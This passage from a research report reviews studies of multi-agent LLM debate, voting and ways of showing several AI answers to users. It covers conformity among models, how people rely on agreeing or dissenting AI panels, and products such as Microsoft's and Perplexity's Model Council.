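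The figures for Qwen on MMLU are closer to what Choi and colleagues' model predicts. After reading the others' answers, advisers corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. These percentages apply to groups of different sizes, so the higher correction rate doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the advisers lose about 7.7 right answers and gain about 7.6, so accuracy stays about the same.

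### Ending a debate by vote or by consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues tested whether the rule for ending a debate matters. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, discussed questions from six tests. Each panel used one of four kinds of vote or one of the three consensus thresholds to end its discussion. The table shows the average for each kind of rule, excluding one voting method that often failed to produce a decision. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the rest are accuracies.

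| Test | Vote after discussion | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic knowledge | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| GPQA, specialised science | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 56.7% | 43.6% |
| StrategyQA, multi-step reasoning | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 54.8% | 28.4% |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, but the evidence is more mixed than this rule suggests. Voting's advantage in reasoning comes almost entirely from SQuAD and MuSR. On MMLU and GPQA, consensus led by less than the typical variation between repeated runs, so MMLU-Pro is the clearest case for consensus. Consensus also did better on the SQuAD questions that the text could not answer, where the right response is to say so.

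Consensus panels stopped after 1.42 rounds on average and voting panels after 3.38, because voting panels had to talk for three rounds before voting. In the standard set-up, the advisers responded in turn, so a later speaker could agree with an earlier one before working out its own answer. Kaesberg and colleagues improved scores by up to 3.3% by making every adviser write a draft before reading anything. A second method, which restricted communication while the advisers refined their answers, improved scores by up to 7.4%. On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds before the vote and rise slightly with more advisers.

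In approval voting, each adviser can vote for any number of answers. Panels using this method reached no decision in 59% of cases because the advisers often approved every answer.

### How readily models follow a group

A model that changes its answer after reading four others may be responding to their reasons or only to how many there are. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured the effect of numbers alone. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA and ETHICS (moral judgements). Before answering, the model read a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given a particular answer. The sentence included no reasons, and the group's answer was right half the time, so it contained no useful information.

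The models followed nine unanimous but mistaken sources at these rates:

| Dataset | Nine other language models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway. On BoolQ, the models got 10% to 12% of questions wrong when they read nothing about a group. Reading about nine mistaken language models raised that rate by only about five percentage points, while reading about experts raised it by about 25. On the moral questions, some models already disagreed with the dataset's label more than a third of the time.

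A group can also weaken a model's support for its answer without changing that answer. Bajaj and Tiganj directly measured the probabilities Llama 3.3 70B gave to "yes" and "no" on BoolQ. Reading that nine language models had given the wrong answer multiplied the odds of that answer by a geometric mean of about 40. Reading that nine experts had given it multiplied the odds by about 2,900. The model often favored the right answer so strongly at first that this answer remained more probable even after a large shift.

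In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. When this made a model change its answer, it moved towards the human's answer in 81% to 95% of cases if the prompt called the person an expert, but in only 28% to 40% if it called the person a friend. Debate systems often give their advisers expert titles to make them think differently. Those titles might also make the advisers defer to one another more, although Bajaj and Tiganj did not test this.

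These rates do not carry over directly to a real debate, where the advisers also read arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna's advisers did read arguments, and they adopted the previous round's most common answer between 26.5% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Following the majority is often sensible because the majority is often right, but it becomes harmful when the advisers treat one another's repeated mistakes as new evidence. Showing each adviser fewer answers did little to reduce how often it followed the majority. On GSM-Hard, the rate for Qwen's advisers fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% when each read two others' answers instead of nine.

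### When debate has helped

Debate has beaten voting mainly when a vote had no clear winner or the program controlled what the advisers read. Hu and colleagues compared a single answer, a three-sample vote, and a debate in which two copies of a model exchanged three rounds of messages before a moderator decided. Each method had a limit of 960 output tokens per question.

Debate was the best of the three methods in only one of four comparisons. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require facts from several passages, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 43.7% with debate, compared with 40.3% with voting. Ministral 3 8B did slightly worse with debate on the same test. On school arithmetic, Llama's accuracy was 60.7% with debate, compared with 83.3% with voting.

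Llama's gain on MuSiQue came from the 74 of the 300 questions on which its three votes were all different. On those questions, the debate corrected 16 of the vote's errors and introduced two. When at least two votes matched, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 35. Ministral showed the same pattern less strongly. This makes sense, because three different answers contain no majority, but the debaters can still compare the reasons behind them.

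A program could therefore vote first and start a debate only if all three answers differ. This rule reached 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points above each model's best single method, though these gains could be due to chance. The rule also misses most of the cases where debate would help, since 31 of Llama's 47 corrections came on questions where two or three votes matched. (The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous errors, but only 17 were.) Debate also produced far more text than voting on MuSiQue (for Llama, a median of 518 tokens compared with 26), so some of its advantage may come from the extra reasoning.

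*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes what the advisers receive. After each round, another model selects the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. The program passes these on word for word, along with the result of the last vote and a score for how uncertain each answer was. If two advisers answer A and one answers B, the two that answered A receive only the argument for B, so repeated arguments for A no longer drown it out. The third adviser receives all the arguments.

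On average over six tests, this method beat a plain vote for all four small models:

| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The gains over voting range from about one to six percentage points. Ordinary debate also beat voting for two of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B, though Choi and colleagues found the opposite for that model on a similar set of tests. The comparison evidently depends on details such as prompts and samples of questions. Selecting dissent is also risky, because a wrong minority gets the same extra attention as a right one, but the averages suggest that the method saved more right answers than it lost on these tests.

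Stated confidence could help advisers judge which arguments to take seriously. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that confidence scores can guide a panel towards a correct consensus. But the raw scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing models was right, and one model could give much lower scores than another even when it was correct. A program therefore has to calibrate the scores, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rewards models during training for stating accurate confidence and for using the others' confidence well. Both methods are meant to break the balance in Choi and colleagues' model by giving right answers more influence.

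### What agreement after a debate is worth

When five models answer separately, each one that agrees adds evidence that the answer is right. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a 5 to 0 vote is right 98.6% of the time. After a debate, the fifth model may agree because it has read the other four answers, so its vote adds much less evidence.

Suppose a debate always ends with every adviser adopting the first round's majority answer. Every panel is then unanimous, and its answer is right 83.7% of the time, the same as an ordinary vote of five. But some of these answers began as 3 to 2 votes, and those are right only 70% of the time. The user sees "5 of 5" in every case and can no longer tell which answers began as close votes. If the advisers instead became unanimous while their average accuracy stayed at 70%, as in Choi and colleagues' model, the unanimous answer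 would be right only 70% of the time.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate can increase agreement while lowering accuracy. On the MMLU questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's advisers supported the most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. But the debating panels were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the panels that revised alone, so a user who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the less accurate panel.

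*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that disagreement almost disappeared after one round of debate, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one vote with a vote from a verification step corrected some decisions before the debate but had no effect afterwards, because a single vote can reverse a 3 to 2 result but not a 5 to 0 one. A developer who wants to check the answers should therefore do so before the debate.

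Training can also produce agreement. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that after models were trained on responses that supported the consensus, the share of questions on which all three advisers agreed rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Part of this increase probably came from better formatting, since the share of unreadable responses fell from 11% to 0.6%. Whatever the training did for accuracy, the increase in agreement does not measure how much more trustworthy a unanimous answer became.

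The advisers' confidence after a debate is a poor substitute for independent agreement. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with being right, but 0.69 with first-round confidence. The advisers mostly kept their initial confidence through the debate, whether or not it was justified. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

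*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested measures of uncertainty on the final answers of multi-agent systems, including debates. It scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one; 50% is no better than guessing. The best existing measures averaged 63.0% with Llama 4 Scout and 64.9% with GPT-4o mini. Averaging the models' confidence over every adviser and every round, instead of using only the final answer, raised these figures to 70.3% and 71.5%. Giving less weight to revisions that relied on unconfident advisers raised them to 74.9% and 74.0%.

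The earlier rounds therefore contain useful information that the final answer lacks. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, no measure of this kind can detect an error that all the advisers confidently share. Their results also concern the probabilities that models assign to their own text, not how often a unanimous panel is right before and after a debate. A developer needs that comparison before showing agreement to users as a sign of reliability.

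None of the debate experiments above included users, so they do not show how much people trust a post-debate consensus or how often they follow it. Masłowski and Chudziak's participants only rated written reports of debates. Xue and colleagues found higher ratings for predictions from several algorithms, so "All five models agreed after discussion" could impress users more than a 3 to 2 vote, although the consensus may contain less information.

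### Two debates about the drugs

In the drug case, where one of the two dissenting advisers names a documented interaction, a debate could end either way.

In the first version, the interaction persuades the majority. Suppose each of the three advisers that answered "yes" starts with 4 for "no" and 6 for "yes", a 40% belief in "no". If every answer counts once, reading two noes and three yeses keeps that belief at (4 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 40%. But if the answer naming the interaction counts as much as five plain answers, the belief rises to (4 + 1 + 5) / (10 + 1 + 5 + 3), or 53%. Some of the three will probably change to "no", so the advisers will read more noes in the next round. The panel may end by agreeing on the right answer, which an equally weighted vote on the first answers could not have produced.

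However, an invented interaction could be just as persuasive as a real one. The advisers have only read the claim, so their agreement does not confirm that the interaction exists unless one of them looks it up.

In the second version, the advisers are swayed by how many of them gave each answer. The two that answered no start with a count of 6 for "no" and 4 for "yes". Reading three yeses and two noes brings the counts to 8 and 7, so their belief in "no" falls from 60% to 53%, and each is now almost as likely to answer yes as no. If both answer yes, all five agree that the combination is safe. The interaction is still in the record of the first round, but no adviser argues for it any longer.

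The user sees five advisers in agreement in both versions, even before a meta-agent writes up the debate and perhaps makes the agreement sound firmer still. The program can tell the two apart if it keeps the first answers, which takes no extra calls to a model. After the first debate it could report:

"Three advisers first said the combination was safe. They changed their answer after another adviser named a documented interaction."

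After the second, it could report:

"Two advisers first said the combination was unsafe, and one of them named a documented interaction. Both later changed their answers, but no adviser explained why the interaction would not matter."

The second report should make a careful user ask a pharmacist, although all five advisers ended by saying yes.

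## Showing every answer instead of one

A system can also show the user every answer instead of combining them. The user can then see any disagreement, which can warn them that at least one answer is wrong. They can see a correct minority answer that a vote would discard and a synthesis might leave out. They also make the decision themselves, which is useful when they know something about their situation that they did not tell the models.

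The most obvious drawback is that five answers take about five times as long to read as one. A user who cannot tell which is right may also end up more confused. Some people will pick the answer they already believed, and others will weigh the answers carefully but still do worse than if they had followed a simple rule.

Researchers have tested parts of both arguments, but some measured what people think of the AI, others how well people understand the text, and others how often people reach the right answer. Most studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so today's users probably see conflicting answers less often than the participants did, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

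### Disagreement as a warning

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages from an "AI assistant", and then answered three questions, including the original one again. GPT-3.5 wrote one passage with the right answer, the United Kingdom, and one with a wrong answer, Germany. The researchers edited the passages to contain similar details and paraphrased them to make more versions, so they could control how many of a participant's passages were right.

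Conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations. This small drop is reasonable, because a model that names two different countries deserves less confidence. It would be a problem if it persisted with a very good model, so Lee and colleagues resampled their data to imitate models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, people who saw a single passage rated the AI highest. The drop from showing two passages shrank as accuracy rose, but the drop from showing three changed much less. Users who always see three answers might therefore underrate a capable model.

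Conflict also raised people's scores on the three questions, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues call this score comprehension, but it partly measures accuracy. One question asked for the country and another for a detail that depended on the country, so someone who understood a wrong passage would lose marks on both. Scores rose on these two questions but not on the third, about a detail that was the same in every passage. The conflict probably made people think harder about the disputed point, rather than read everything more carefully. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

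The gain modestly supports showing several answers. It was significant with two passages but not with three, and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right. The unadjusted averages were similar whether or not the passages conflicted.

A contradiction within a single answer can also make people less likely to agree with it. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers written by GPT-4o. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share would be about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of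 the time when it did not.

The contradictions helped, but most people still accepted a wrong answer with the evidence against it on the screen. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimate comes from three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways too. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not test how often a contradiction would make people abandon a right answer.

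Showing every answer gives users no warning when all the models are wrong in the same way, which can happen if they have learned the same false claim. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 57 people read one passage, or several matching ones, that contradicted their first answer, and 54 of them switched to the answer in the passages. Of the 19 who had been right at first, 18 switched to the wrong country.

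### How well people choose

Lee and colleagues' counts can also be used to calculate RAIR (switching to correct advice) and RSR (resisting wrong advice). When the passages split 2 to 1, "advice" means the majority answer.

| | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages that split 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| RSR | 1 of 19 (5%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

RAIR and RSR add up to 1 for a person who follows advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. Here the sums were 1.00 when the passages agreed and 1.02 when they split, so participants could hardly tell good advice from bad in either case. The split made them more sceptical of the majority answer, but about equally so whether it was right or wrong.

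The 54 people in the right-hand column, who had all at first disagreed with the majority, would have done better to follow it. If they all had, 38 would have been right instead of 32. At the switching rates in the table, following the majority is better whenever it is right in more than about 52% of such disagreements. Similarly, in older research on human advice, people who chose among opinions rarely beat a simple average. Following the majority suits people who know little about the question, because an expert's disagreement is itself a reason to doubt the majority.

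The experiment made choosing unusually hard, since the passages gave similar reasons and participants could not look anything up. Some said they chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent", and others said they chose the one that fitted what they already knew. People who read a wrong passage first were less likely to name the right country, even after adjustment for how many of their passages were right. A program that lists every answer should therefore shuffle them, so that the same model's answer does not always come first.

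People choose better when they have something to check. Kim and colleagues included source links with some of the answers in their experiment. Among answers without an explanation, the links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The split passages, by contrast, had reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a language model provides.

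### When the minority is right

Showing every answer is most useful when a minority of the answers are right and the user can see why. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions. Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4, a list of ten answers, and another list of ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences.

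One of the questions was a puzzle that asked which of three people from different families has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa and Olive are each the youngest in theirs, but Clarissa has a brother and Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, because Keira's brother must be younger than she is.

Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a list of ten answers to a puzzle. Eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a vote on the opening sentences would return Keira, which is wrong. A reader with the full list can work through the reasoning in a minute or two, and may notice that two of the eight answers begin with Keira but conclude that the answer is Clarissa. Newer models should solve this puzzle easily, but the same thing can happen with harder questions.

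Participants drew different conclusions from the lists. One who saw the puzzle said that many different answers would suggest the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". The puzzle shows the danger of trusting an answer because it is repeated, since GPT-4 made the same mistake in most of its ten answers.

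Disagreement did not always lower trust either. One participant took the varied answers about who invented the lightbulb as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted a longer list more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". A long enough list will contain something almost anyone approves of, so this kind of trust has little to do with whether the advice is good.

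These opposite reactions may help explain the questionnaire results. Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference between one answer and ten, with or without colours, in trust, workload or how human-like the model seemed. With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure whether people reached the right answer.

### Making several answers easier to compare

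The lack of a difference in workload is surprising, because ten answers contain far more text than one. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have read the lists closely enough to feel the extra work. Participants had at most four minutes for ten uncoloured answers, compared with two minutes for one.

When users are shown several answers, much of their reading goes to differences that do not matter. Before their experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 60 pairs of GPT-3.5 answers by asking the model the same question twice, rephrasing it, or asking whether its answer was correct. Some pairs gave different main answers. Others gave the same main answer with more details, different details or longer explanations of the same details. The most common difference was wording alone, so a user who reads both answers in full may find that they say the same thing.

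A program can do some of this sorting. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sends a question to DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini. If the answers differ greatly, it recommends showing them side by side. If they overlap, a language model divides each answer into small units of meaning and looks for matches. The interface merges points shared by several models into plain text and uses a model's colour to highlight any point that only that model made. Where the models wrote different things about the same point, it keeps each version and lets the user switch between them with arrows.

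Shi and colleagues had 18 people complete 12 tasks with LLMartini and another 12 by moving between the models' own pages and combining the answers by hand. With LLMartini, tasks took 2.59 minutes on average instead of 3.40, and participants rated their workload at 40.6 out of 100 instead of 59.7. They did not compare LLMartini with a single answer, or test whether the finished texts were correct or whether people trusted them appropriately.

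There seems to be demand for such tools, at least among young people. In a survey of 383 people with an average age of 24, Shi and colleagues found that 93% used two or more models. The researchers also gave 19 people a simpler version of the interface for a week. These users said one or two models were enough to check a factual answer, but they wanted more for creative writing and other tasks with no single right answer. They particularly valued useful points they had not expected, which a vote or synthesis could easily remove.

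The colours in LLMartini may also mislead users about reliability. Shi and colleagues left shared text unhighlighted partly to indicate "high consensus and reliability", and some users treated it as a "quality filter". But models often share errors, so a false claim can appear unhighlighted while a correct warning from one model stands out as an exception. Some users also found that merging long answers dropped details, so they went back to the originals.

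### Hiding doubtful claims

A program could also remove doubtful claims instead of marking them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested these approaches on 148 IBM employees, who read biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the individual statements in a biography were wrong. Human annotators had already identified the errors, so the researchers could highlight them, remove them or replace them with vaguer statements that were true.

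Each participant read four biographies, all shown in the same design. After each biography, they judged whether a particular statement about the person was correct, and could check Wikipedia first. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was.

| Design | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Errors highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
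| Errors removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Errors made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Trust was significantly higher in the two groups that never saw the errors. These groups also judged significantly more statements correctly than the group that saw the errors highlighted, but not significantly more than the group that read the original text. Highlighting the errors did not increase trust, and the group that saw the highlights made the least accurate judgements of the five.

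This is good evidence for correcting a text before showing it, but it does not justify hiding minority answers. Do and Geyer knew which statements were false, so they hid only false claims. A system answering a new question does not have that knowledge. A common substitute, which Do and Geyer mention, is to ask for several answers and treat any claim that appears only once as doubtful. In the drug case, only one of five advisers names the documented interaction, so this method would mark the most important claim as doubtful and the program would hide it.

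The user might not notice the loss. Participants in Do and Geyer's experiment did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete than the originals, even though a mark showed where text was missing. They could check the text against Wikipedia, but a user who sees only the edited answer may have nothing to compare it with.

### What Microsoft and Perplexity show their users

Two companies now offer designs that fall between showing a single answer and showing every answer. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Microsoft announced two modes, Critique and Council, for Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from the web and an organisation's own documents.

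Critique, the default mode, produces one report. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, an OpenAI GPT model writes the report, and Anthropic's Claude then revises it to improve its structure, completeness and citations. The user sees only the revised version, so any disagreement between the two models is hidden.

Council, or Model Council, sends the question to GPT and Claude at the same time and keeps both full reports. Another model, the judge, adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. The summary can include differences of degree or interpretation as well as direct contradictions.

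Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, also has a product called Model Council, but with a different design. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* reports that the product sends each question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A meta-agent, which Perplexity calls a synthesiser, then resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that shows where the models agreed and differed.

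The two products differ most in how they handle conflicts between models' answers. Perplexity's synthesiser can resolve a conflict while writing its answer, and if it chooses wrongly, it may omit the correct claim. Thomson Reuters warns of this in a commentary on AI advisers, arguing that designers must deliberately preserve disagreement because agreement between models often reflects shared blind spots. Microsoft's version is safer in this respect because the user can go back to both reports.

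Many users probably won't read every answer they are shown. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on at least one source in only 26% of the cases where an answer had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, although people who click may also be more careful. If users treat the full reports in Model Council as they treated these links, most will read only the summary. The summary therefore has to include every disagreement that could change the user's decision.

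Microsoft also promises that Model Council lets people choose or combine reports "with higher confidence", and calls Critique's reports "easier to trust". Perplexity promises a "higher-confidence answer" in its launch listing, Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products and don't measure what users believe or do.

Microsoft's evidence is about the quality of Critique's reports. On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper. It also scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The announcement has no such figures for Council.

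GPT-5.2 graded these reports, and a GPT model also writes Critique's drafts, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. Microsoft's use of a language model as grader is normal, since all the comparable benchmarks with open-ended tasks listed in *DRACO* (2026) do the same. Even if the scores are accurate, they do not show that users trust the reports to the right degree. Better presentation could raise users' confidence by more than the gain in accuracy warrants.

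Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity begins its case for the product with internal data showing that models' performance varies between coding, research and creative work. This variation is a reason to ask several models, but it doesn't show that people judge the combined answer well.

A second model's answer should make a user more confident when it agrees with the first and less confident when it conflicts. Suppose two models are each right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 58% of questions, and when they agree they are right 84.5% of the time. On the other 42% they disagree, and a user who cannot tell which is right has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. The average is still 70%, the same as with one model, but the user has a better idea of which answers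 to doubt. A general promise that a product like Model Council will raise confidence is therefore justified only for questions on which the models agree.

### Two displays for the drug question

In the drug case, a full list might look like this:

1. Yes. Doctors often prescribe these drugs together, and most people tolerate them well.
2. Yes, at normal doses. Take them with food to avoid an upset stomach.
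3. Yes. They treat different conditions, so there is no problem with taking both.
4. No. You should not combine medicines without advice.
5. No. There is a documented interaction. The first drug slows the breakdown of the second, which can build up to a harmful level.

Everything the models wrote is here, but the most useful sentence comes last. A user in a hurry may stop after three yeses, and a user who hoped for a yes has three answers that support it. Shuffling the answers would only sometimes put the interaction first. Colours like those in LLMartini would highlight the interaction because only one model mentioned it, but they would highlight the advice about food for the same reason. In a real product, each answer could also be a page long.

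A summary that keeps the dissent could appear above the list:

"The models gave different answers about whether this combination is safe. One answer included a warning about a documented interaction: 'The first drug slows the breakdown of the second, which can build up to a harmful level.' The other four did not mention it. Three answers were yes and two were no. It's best to ask a pharmacist about this interaction before you take the drugs together. All five answers are below."

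The warning comes before the count because a user who first reads that three of five models answered yes may not read on. The summary quotes the warning word for word, so the meta-agent cannot soften it.

This layout gives a false warning the same prominence as a true one. That is reasonable here, because an unnecessary question to a pharmacist does little harm compared with a harmful interaction. But if one model wrongly told a patient to stop taking an essential medicine, putting that advice at the top could do more harm than leaving it in the list.

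## How agreement and dissent among AI advisers change people's decisions

When a display shows several answers, people can see how many of them agree. They may follow the majority because they take its agreement as evidence that the answer is right, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because they want to avoid standing apart from the group, which is called normative conformity.

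In classic experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines, where the right answer was easy to see. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it in 37% of trials on average, Tsuchiya and Baba report. Lee and Lee (2026) add in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* that the effect peaked with a majority of three people and weakened when even one other person disagreed with the group.

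People don't have to feel embarrassed in front of a computer program, so an AI panel might not create the same social pressure as a human group. Its agreement could still persuade people as evidence that its answer is right. Three recent experiments examined how people respond to AI panels.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 online workers for an experiment in Japanese. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions in one of three tasks. In the Income task, they read a person's age, education, occupation and similar details and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year in the United States around 1994. In the Recidivism task, they predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. In the Dating task, they predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again.

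For each case, participants answered and rated their confidence. They then read the advisers' predictions and reasons, one adviser at a time, and ticked the details each had relied on before answering again. Of the 348 participants, 260 saw one, three or five advisers in a plain format, and the other 88 saw three advisers with faces and names.

Each adviser was a decision tree, not a language model. A decision tree is a small program that makes predictions by applying a series of simple tests to the details of a case. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 cases and kept the 30 to 36 that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, so every adviser was 70% accurate. GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation of each prediction, using the three details that had most influenced it. Participants therefore read reasons that sounded like a chatbot's, but the trees' predictions determined which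 advisers agreed on each case. A panel of language models may agree more often, or on different kinds of question.

Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. In the Income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. The difference was significant (p = 0.012), but it is only about 1.5 more correct answers in 50. In the Dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% (p = 0.002). In the Recidivism task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Panels of five did not significantly beat a single adviser on any task, though the Dating result was close to significance (p = 0.064).

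Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels help and that larger ones bring no further benefit. This conclusion is stronger than their data support, since each group had only 26 to 32 people. A result that just misses significance could still reflect a real gain, and they do not report that five advisers did significantly worse than three. A safer conclusion is that going from one adviser to three helped on two of the three tasks, and that the experiment was too small to show whether adding two more made any difference.

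Participants could have matched most of these scores by copying a single adviser throughout, which would have made them right exactly 70% of the time. The median participant in the Dating task scored below 70% even with three advisers.

Panel size had no significant effect on how often people switched to right advice (RAIR) or resisted wrong advice (RSR), but the way the panel voted had a large effect.

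### Unanimity, a lone dissenter and a close split

With three advisers, the vote on a yes-or-no question is either 3 to 0 or 2 to 1. Participants relied on the majority very differently in the two cases:

| Task | RAIR, 3 to 0 | RAIR, 2 to 1 | RSR, 3 to 0 | RSR, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Recidivism | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

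In the Income task, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 90% of the time when the panel was right. When the panel was wrong, they kept their own right answer only 21% of the time. With a single dissenter on the panel, participants switched to right answers about half as often and resisted wrong ones nearly three times as often.

RAIR and RSR add up to roughly 1 in every case (0.91 to 1.11), as they did in the experiment about Nobel laureates. Unanimity made people follow the panel more and dissent made them follow it less, but neither made them much better at telling when it was right.

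Panels of five can split in two more ways. The next table shows, for all panel sizes, how often participants who disagreed with the majority, or with their single adviser, switched to that answer. As a benchmark, the last column gives the chance that the majority was right in such a disagreement if each adviser was right 70% of the time, the participant was right 64% of the time, and all their errors were independent.

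| Vote | Income | Recidivism | Dating | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 54% | 33% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 88% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 97% |

People followed larger margins more, as they should. According to the benchmark, only the margin should matter, but people switched less often when there were more dissenters, even when the margin was the same. They followed a 4 to 1 majority less than a 3 to 0 majority in every task, and they followed a 3 to 2 majority less than a single adviser.

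One explanation is that a dissenter relieves the pressure to conform, as an ally did for Asch's participants. Another is that people read dissent as a sign that the question is hard, which it often is. The comparison is also between different participants, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these particular differences statistically.

The study's own tests compared the three kinds of vote within panels of five. A lone dissenter significantly reduced switching in the Recidivism and Dating tasks but not in the Income task. Less switching did not always help. In the Recidivism task, participants rejected more correct advice when there was one dissenter, with RAIR falling to 0.35 from 0.68 with a unanimous panel. They were not measurably better at resisting wrong advice, as RSR went from 0.58 to 0.50, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

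Even so, participants' accuracy improved between their first and final answers in all three tasks after a 4 to 1 vote, but did not improve significantly in any of them after a 3 to 2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, but a close vote also contains little information. At a benchmark of 57%, even a user who handled the advice perfectly would gain very little.

People's confidence also depended on the margin of the vote. On a scale from 0 to 6, unanimous panels of three raised it by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and 2 to 1 votes lowered it by about 0.2. In panels of five, a 3 to 2 vote lowered confidence significantly in the Income task (from 3.79 to 3.17) and the Recidivism task (from 3.54 to 3.13), but after a 4 to 1 vote it stayed level or rose slightly. The figures therefore show a single dissenting opinion making people more cautious only in panels of three, though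 Tsuchiya and Baba write more generally that even one can have this effect.

### How much the unanimous panels deserved

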